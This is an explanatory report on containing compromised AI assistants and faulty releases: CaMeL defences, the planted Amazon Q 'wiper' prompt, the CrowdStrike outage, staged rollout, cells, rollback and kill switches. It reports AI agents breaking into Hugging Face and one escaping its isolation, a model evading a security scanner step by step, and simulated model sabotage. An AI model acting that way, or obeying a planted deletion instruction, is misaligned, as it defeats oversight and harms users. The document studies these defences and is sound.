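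On a separate set of professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but on four of their five models it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence did.

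Part of the loss of usefulness comes from vague requests. If someone tells an assistant to do everything on their to-do list, a model that isn't allowed to read the list can't plan the steps. People often use assistants this way, and Ma and colleagues found that such requests were also the easiest to attack. Without any defence, 87.5% of attacks on them succeeded with GPT-4o-mini, compared with at most 63.9% when the user had said what to do.

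*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of similar designs, reports gaps in CaMeL's protection and finds that some tasks are possible only if the designer relaxes the rules. For example, an assistant might have to ask the user before doing anything a document suggests, which would bring back approval fatigue if it asked too often.

Neither CaMeL nor an approval screen inside the assistant can stop a thief who sends email directly with a stolen access token. The mail service still scans these messages, so it needs its own filter even if every assistant connected to it follows strict rules.

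## Amazon Q and CrowdStrike: limiting how far one bad release spreads

Filters, approval screens and rules about recipients are part of an assistant's software, which its maker can replace for every user at once. An attacker who gets a change into an official release could switch these protections off. In July 2025 an outsider got a destructive instruction into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, though the instruction didn't work. A year earlier, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed more than eight million computers with one faulty update, which shows how fast a release can spread when machines accept it automatically.

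### The Amazon Q release

Many programmers use Amazon Q through an extension for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Amazon keeps the extension's code on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* reports that a hacker did so on 13 July 2025 and claimed to have then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". The hacker added an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon published the instruction on 17 July in version 1.84.0.

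AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, attributes the breach to an access token in the system that builds the extension. The token had excessive permissions, which let the hacker change the public code. The build system automatically included the change in the next release.

The planted code ran whenever someone opened the extension. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of software flaws, explains that a syntax error stopped the code from passing the instruction to the assistant. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. The error may have been deliberate, since 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater". Either way, Amazon's checks failed to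 stop the code from being released.

If the code had worked, the assistant would have received the instruction from its own extension, much as if the user had typed it. A defence like CaMeL trusts the user's request and distrusts everything else, so it would have trusted this instruction too.

It is unclear how many people had the bad version. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but that total counts every installation since its launch. CyberInsider puts downloads of version 1.84.0 in the thousands and reports that Amazon replaced it on 19 July, after at least 48 hours. But TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that Amazon noticed the problem on 23 July and released a clean version the next day. The bad version was therefore available for between two days and a week.

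Amazon cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It couldn't remove the copies people already had, so it asked them to update. In its first notice, on 23 July, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that no users were affected. Two days later it acknowledged that the code had gone out with the extension.

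### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends Falcon new rules for recognising attacks, and in 2024 customers' computers installed these without anyone having to approve them.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that could refer to 21 pieces of information when Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never looked it up. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the rule because the checker was also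 written to expect 21 items.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That is an average of over 100,000 a minute. The Google Docs worm of 2017, which needed each victim to click, spread far more slowly.

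Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't received it yet but didn't repair the others. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so someone had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

A malicious CrowdStrike update would have spread as fast as the faulty one did. Nobody attacked CrowdStrike, though, so the case isn't evidence that an outsider could have used its update channel. A change to a platform assistant can spread even faster because the assistant runs on the operator's servers and users don't have to download anything. The operator can also undo the change centrally, which CrowdStrike couldn't do for computers that wouldn't start.

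### Releasing to 1% first

In a staged release, a company gives an update to a small group, watches what happens, then moves on to larger groups. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program this way, starting with its own staff and early adopters, according to The Stack. It didn't stage the release of its detection rules, which were meant to respond quickly to new threats.

After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing rules in stages as well. A new rule first goes through a small trial, called a canary test, and then goes out to a series of larger groups. After each step, the company waits and collects data on how the rule is affecting computers, and it withdraws the rule if there is a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules.

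To see how much difference this could make, suppose CrowdStrike had sent the faulty rule to 1% of computers, then to 10%, 50% and finally everyone, with two hours between steps. CrowdStrike hasn't published its actual percentages or waiting times, so these are invented. If the rule would eventually have crashed 8 million computers, the damage depends on when the company notices:

| When the company stops the release | Computers crashed | Computers spared |
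|---|---|---|
| In the first 2 hours | 80,000 | 7,920,000 |
| After 2 to 4 hours | 800,000 | 7,200,000 |
| After 4 to 6 hours | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| After more than 6 hours | 8,000,000 | 0 |

The wait between steps has to be longer than the time it takes to find a problem. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the real update. At that speed, it would have stopped the staged release 42 minutes before the second step, sparing 7.92 million computers. If the steps had been only an hour apart, the second group would have had the update for 18 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it, and up to 800,000 computers could have crashed.

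A fault that crashes 80,000 computers might take longer to find than one that crashes eight million, because fewer people would complain. But software that counts how many computers have stopped responding would easily detect 80,000. The first group to receive a release also has to resemble the other users. CrowdStrike's faulty rule affected only Windows, so a trial on the company's own Macs would not have revealed the problem.

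For the largest assistants, even a first release to 1% of users would reach too many people. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so 1% is 12 million. An operator could begin with its own employees and then move to 0.01% of users, or 120,000 people. That would limit the number of victims but not the harm to each of them. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of Amazon's response, pointed out that the instruction in Amazon Q would have been catastrophic even if it had worked on only one installation.

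### When the payload waits

A staged release limits the damage only if the harm appears while few computers have the update. A payload that does nothing for its first eight hours would pass every step in the example above and reach all 8 million computers before it acted.

If each copy acts eight hours after it is installed, the first group is still harmed first. The company then has a couple of hours before the second group's copies act, and may be able to remove them in time. If all the copies act on the same date, such as the day before an election, the company gets no such warning.

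Longer stages force an attacker to wait longer, which gives people more time to find the planted code in the public release. Security researchers found the Amazon Q instruction within a week, although it had never worked. If Amazon had kept the release at 1% of installations for that week, at most about 9,600 of the 964,000 would have received it. But a week is a long time to delay every update, and researchers can't inspect a change that exists only on an operator's servers.

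Harm that is hard to see has much the same effect as delayed harm. A line in a system prompt that slants answers about a tax doesn't crash anything, so to catch it, the operator would have to ask the old and new versions the same questions before moving on to the next group. To check for delayed changes, testers can also set the clock forward in an isolated copy of the software.

### Cells, second approvals and rollback

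**Dividing users into cells** gives more lasting protection than staged release, which protects people only until the last stage. The operator runs many separate copies of its service, each with its own servers, settings and keys, and assigns every user to one. If ChatGPT were split into 100 equal cells, an intruder who took over one would reach about 12 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The operator could also shut down that cell without affecting the others. Giving each customer separate keys applies the same principle on a smaller scale, and might have slowed the thieves who robbed Drift's customers.

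Cells fail to contain an attack when they share something the attacker controls. If one system can update all 100 cells at once, a bad release reaches all of them, however well the operator has separated the servers. Cells also cost more to run because each needs its own spare capacity. As with the Zendesk spam, someone also has to add up the totals across all the cells.

**Two-person approval** means one employee proposes a change and another must approve it before it goes out. As with changes to Grok's prompt, this works best as a coded limit. The release software stores a fingerprint of the exact version the second person approved and blocks anything that doesn't match.

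At Amazon, a rule like this should have stopped the planted instruction, because anyone reading the change would have found it alarming. But it would have worked only if the attacker couldn't also use the stolen token to approve changes or switch off the rule. At CrowdStrike, a second person would probably have approved the faulty update, because it looked like the ones before it and had passed the automatic check. Reviewers can also get tired of approving harmless changes, just as users of coding agents do.

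**Automatic rollback** returns users to the previous version without waiting for anyone to decide. Suppose that 0.1% of computers normally stop reporting in any two hours, which is about 80 in a first group of 80,000. If the software counts 500 instead, it withdraws the update and alerts the staff. Setting a lower limit catches bad updates sooner but also cancels more good ones.

Rollback can't recall a message, restore a deleted file or reach a computer that no longer starts. It may also not remove everything an attacker has planted. If the assistant saved a false preference to its memory of a user while the bad version was running, that preference would still be there after the operator restored the previous version. The previous version may also have flaws, as Grok's old instructions did in July 2025.

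### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

A stop switch shuts off a model or an account completely. OpenAI built one for its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt its output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

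Each job needs permission to use a model. When a monitor or a person stops a job, the system marks it as cancelled and the software rejects its next request to the model. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests by default, so an attacker can't keep a job running by disabling that system.

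The 35 seconds doesn't apply to ChatGPT. The system covers research jobs, while OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for shutting a model down.

It also doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

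In total, that is up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. A hijacker with 10,000 accounts, each sending 50 messages an hour, could send 1.4 million messages in that time, but fewer than 5,000 in 35 seconds. Better detection and a clear rule about who may press the switch would therefore prevent far more messages than eliminating the last 35 seconds. The monitor could pause a suspicious job automatically, and a person could then decide whether to restart it. OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet.

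Automatic stopping depends on a monitor that detects the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of them in all ten, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Those tests involved Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and simulated sabotage by the model itself. A sudden flood of identical messages should be much easier to detect.

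OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, makes the stop switch part of a broader three-stage plan. A new model starts in isolated research systems, then goes to employees for ordinary work, and finally to the public, with a safety review before each move. Isolation matters most at the start, while the later stages rely more on the model's training, filters and monitoring. The second stage is itself risky because the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code.

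The employee stage can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI has described a model that, during limited use inside the company, got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt the safeguards to check whole sequences of actions as well as each step. Staged release worked as intended here, although the fault came from the model, not an intruder.

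### New limits at American banks

Several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened the limits on their AI agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. They limit how long an agent can run and block its access to passwords and records. They also separate agents from critical systems, keep test systems apart from live ones, and plan how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down.

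The banks were reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents acted without an outside hijacker. The same limits would also help against a hijacker, because they don't depend on why an agent misbehaves. A time limit is especially useful against an unnoticed hijack. If an agent stops every hour until an employee restarts it, a hijacker gets at most an hour at a time. But AgentWorm's instructions survived restarts, so the bank would also have to clear whatever the agent had saved.

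A plan for working without the agent makes a stop switch more useful. Without one, an employee who knows that pressing the switch will halt all the bank's payments is likely to wait for more evidence, and the attack may be over before they press it.

Banks are also considering "kill switches" that would disconnect a compromised agent, and ways to tell when an agent has started using an employee's login (Gil, 2026, *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own*). In June, 72% of banks had no kill switch for their AI models or process for reporting failures, according to a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks (reported in Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). The figure predates the July break-in and may be lower now.

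Customers' own agents are a separate problem. Except where the law provides otherwise, a new Wells Fargo agreement treats a payment started by a customer's AI agent as authorised by the customer, even if the agent did more than the customer wanted. If a hijacked assistant sent money to a scammer, the customer might bear the loss. This gives customers a reason to be careful but no way to stop the assistant.

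### Security fixes that can't wait

Staged release delays good updates too, including urgent fixes. In 2026, another flaw in the Amazon Q plugins let a malicious project run commands on a programmer's computer if the programmer opened the project and chose to trust it (AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026)). Researchers told AWS on 20 April, and it released a fix on 12 May, according to SC Media. Another six hours for a staged release would have added little to those 22 days.

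Six hours can matter a great deal once attackers are using a flaw. The first stage may even help attackers, because they can find the weakness by comparing the fixed version with the old one while 99% of users still run the old version.

Take a flaw in a program with a million users, and suppose that attackers are hijacking 0.1% of unprotected users every hour. In the schedule above, 99% of users wait two hours for the fix, 90% wait another two, and 50% wait two more. Compared with releasing the fix to everyone at once, the extra victims are about:

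1,000,000 × 0.001 × (2 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.50) = 4,780

If the fix itself is faulty or malicious, and the company notices during the first stage, staging spares 990,000 users. Assuming that both kinds of harm are equally bad, staging is worthwhile if the chance of a bad release is more than 4,780 ÷ 990,000, or about 1 in 200. With two days between stages, the extra victims rise to about 108,000, and staging is worthwhile only if more than one release in nine is bad. In an emergency, it is therefore easy to justify stages of a few hours, but usually not of several days.

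Delaying an update does little harm when nobody is exploiting the flaw it fixes, so a company can use long stages for ordinary updates and short ones for emergencies. CrowdStrike's faulty rule is a good reason not to skip the stages completely. The company sent this security update to everyone at once because speed mattered, but even a short trial on 1% of computers would probably have revealed that it crashed them.

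Attackers could also use an emergency route by labeling a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the second approval should stay in place when the stages get shorter. Finding another employee in the middle of the night may take ten minutes, which in the example above would mean about 170 extra victims.

CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when to update, which gives some of this decision to the people who bear the risk. A hospital may prefer to wait a day while others find the faults. But if most customers wait, few are left to find them, and those who wait longest also get the fixes they need last.
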